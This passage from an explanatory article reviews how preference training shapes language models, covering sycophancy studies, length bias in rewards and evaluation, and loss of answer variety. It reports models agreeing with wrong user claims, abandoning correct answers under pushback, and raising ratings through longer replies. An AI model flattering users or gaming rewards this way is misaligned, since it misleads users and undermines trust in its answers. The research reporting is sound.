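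Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined three sets of human comparisons. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dialogues, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. On invalid moral claims, however, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Raters' preference for agreement therefore depends on who they are and the instructions they are given.

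AI feedback can introduce the same preference through its rubrics. In one study, researchers asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on 20 such rubrics, and on 20 more that rewarded the opposite of each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first group and 36.9% with the second, and the gap grew throughout training. However, the researchers had picked these values because they were likely to cause sycophancy. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

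The case against blaming preferences comes from models whose developers publish a copy after every training stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on each copy of three small models. One test counts how often a model abandons a correct answer under argument, another how often it takes the user's side on a matter of opinion (50% would be neutral), and the third scores advice for excessive validation and similar faults. These are the results in per cent:

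| Test | Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
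| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase, for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The researchers also scored the training data using each model's internal representation of sycophancy, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model were instruction-tuning data.

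Two findings in the same paper mean that preferences could still be a cause. Preferred responses scored higher for sycophancy than rejected ones in all three models' data, so the comparisons did encourage sycophancy. Larger models that had already been through preference training also wrote a good part of the instruction-tuning examples, so the small models may have learned by imitation what other models had learned from raters.

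Sycophantic behaviours can also start at different stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compares two situations in which 13 open models answered multiple-choice questions. In the first, the question included a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Pretrained models already deferred to such claims, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. In the second, the model answered correctly and the user replied that this didn't seem right. Most pretrained models largely kept their answers, while every later version gave them up more often. In the Tülu 3 series, this tendency was strongest after instruction tuning, and DPO then reduced it, whereas in OLMo 2 it grew at each stage.

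Yang and colleagues' pretrained models abandoned far more answers, probably because their test used four increasingly forceful arguments instead of a bare objection.

Counting changed answers can also give a misleading measure of how much a claim influences a model. A model changes its answer only when the claim shifts its preference by more than its original answer's lead. If a pretrained model favours the right answer by 1 nat and its trained successor favours it by 4, a claim that shifts both by 2 nats towards a wrong answer changes only the first model's answer. Yao and colleagues found that later training increased these leads by a factor of two to twenty. Larger leads make a model resist valid corrections as much as bad suggestions.

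### Longer answers

Raters often prefer the longer of two replies, sometimes because it contains more of what they need and sometimes because it looks more thorough. Training can therefore raise a model's ratings by making its replies longer. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, for example, length accounted for about half of the improvement in summaries.

A developer can measure how much of a gain in reward comes from longer replies by comparing replies of similar length. Suppose that before training, 80% of replies are short, with an average reward of 1, and 20% are long, with an average of 2. After training, 20% are short, with an average of 1.1, and 80% are long, with an average of 2.1. The overall average has risen from 1.2 to 1.9, but the average at each length has risen by only 0.1. The other 0.6 comes from writing long replies more often.

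Length-controlled evaluation does something similar for win rates. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices,

log-odds of winning = a + b × (difference in length)

and reports the win rate with the difference set to zero. If a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and the typical difference is one unit, the raw win rate is 71% and the adjusted one is 60%. AlpacaEval's length-adjusted score uses a version of this formula with an extra term for the difficulty of each prompt. The adjustment can't tell padding from content, however. If replies are longer because they include a necessary warning, the regression may attribute part of the warning's value to length.

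Developers can control reply length through the data, the reward or the loss. They can add comparisons in which the shorter reply wins, so that the reward model can't use length as a shortcut. This works if length merely accompanied quality in the original data, but if raters really do like long replies, developers are deliberately overriding that preference. Penalizing length in the reward is simpler, but a fixed penalty per token is the same for an essay as for the answer to a yes-or-no question.

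DPO's loss can favor length because it sums log-ratios over all the tokens in a response. Suppose the preferred reply has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100. Making every token in both more likely by 0.01 nats raises their log-ratios by 2 and 1. The preferred reply gains a lead of 1, although the policy has learned nothing about quality. SimPO averages over tokens instead, so the same change would leave the gap between the replies unchanged. Dr. GRPO similarly corrects a length bias in GRPO.

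Pushing for brevity has its own cost. A strict length penalty could remove the explanations that helped corrections win in Sharma and colleagues' test.

### Fewer different answers

Preference training also makes a model's answers more alike than instruction tuning does, as Kirk and colleagues found. Yao and colleagues' results show the same effect. In the released models they measured, the favourite option had a median probability of between 0.89 and 1.0, well above the models' accuracy, so repeated samples would mostly give the same answer whether or not it was right.

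Loss of variety is easiest to see when no answer should be favoured. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the favoured option was more than a million times as likely as its rival (a gap of over 14 nats). Doubling the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities, would still leave it about a thousand times as likely. The paper attributes this to post-training for following instructions, so preference training may not be the only cause.

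The KL-penalised objective alone doesn't explain the loss of variety, because it keeps equally good answers in the reference model's proportions. Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed that raters change these proportions through typicality bias, a preference for familiar phrasing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains that raters tend to favour responses that a pretrained model finds more likely, even when the responses are equally correct. A reward model that predicts raters' choices perfectly still has this bias, and collecting more comparisons doesn't remove it.

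To see the effect, let the reward be quality plus α × ln π_ref(y), where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β)

Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four equally good jokes. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 3, and the probabilities become 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. The least common joke almost disappears, even though raters found it no less funny than the others.

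The same process could make different companies' models more alike. Two models that start with these probabilities would tell the same joke 30% of the time, rising to 49% after training with the same bias. People who use the models may also produce more similar work. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another.

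Verbalized Sampling, a remedy motivated by typicality bias, needs no training. It prompts the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. Software then draws one answer according to those probabilities, so a model that can describe an even choice but can't make one doesn't have to make the random choice itself. The result still depends on whether the stated probabilities are sensible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends the method for collecting more varied training responses.

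Other methods change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which keeps good but rare responses when it selects preference data; Spectrum Tuning, which trains on varied valid answers; and CRPO, which adds rewards for novelty and surprise. Any of these could add too much variety, since a story still has to make sense and someone asking for the dose of a medicine wants the same correct answer every time.

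Fine-tuned models do not always have too little variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* compared models' outputs with the spread of answers they were supposed to reproduce, and found that some models varied too much. Instruction tuning could bring models closer to the target spread by increasing or reducing variety, depending on the model and the dataset.
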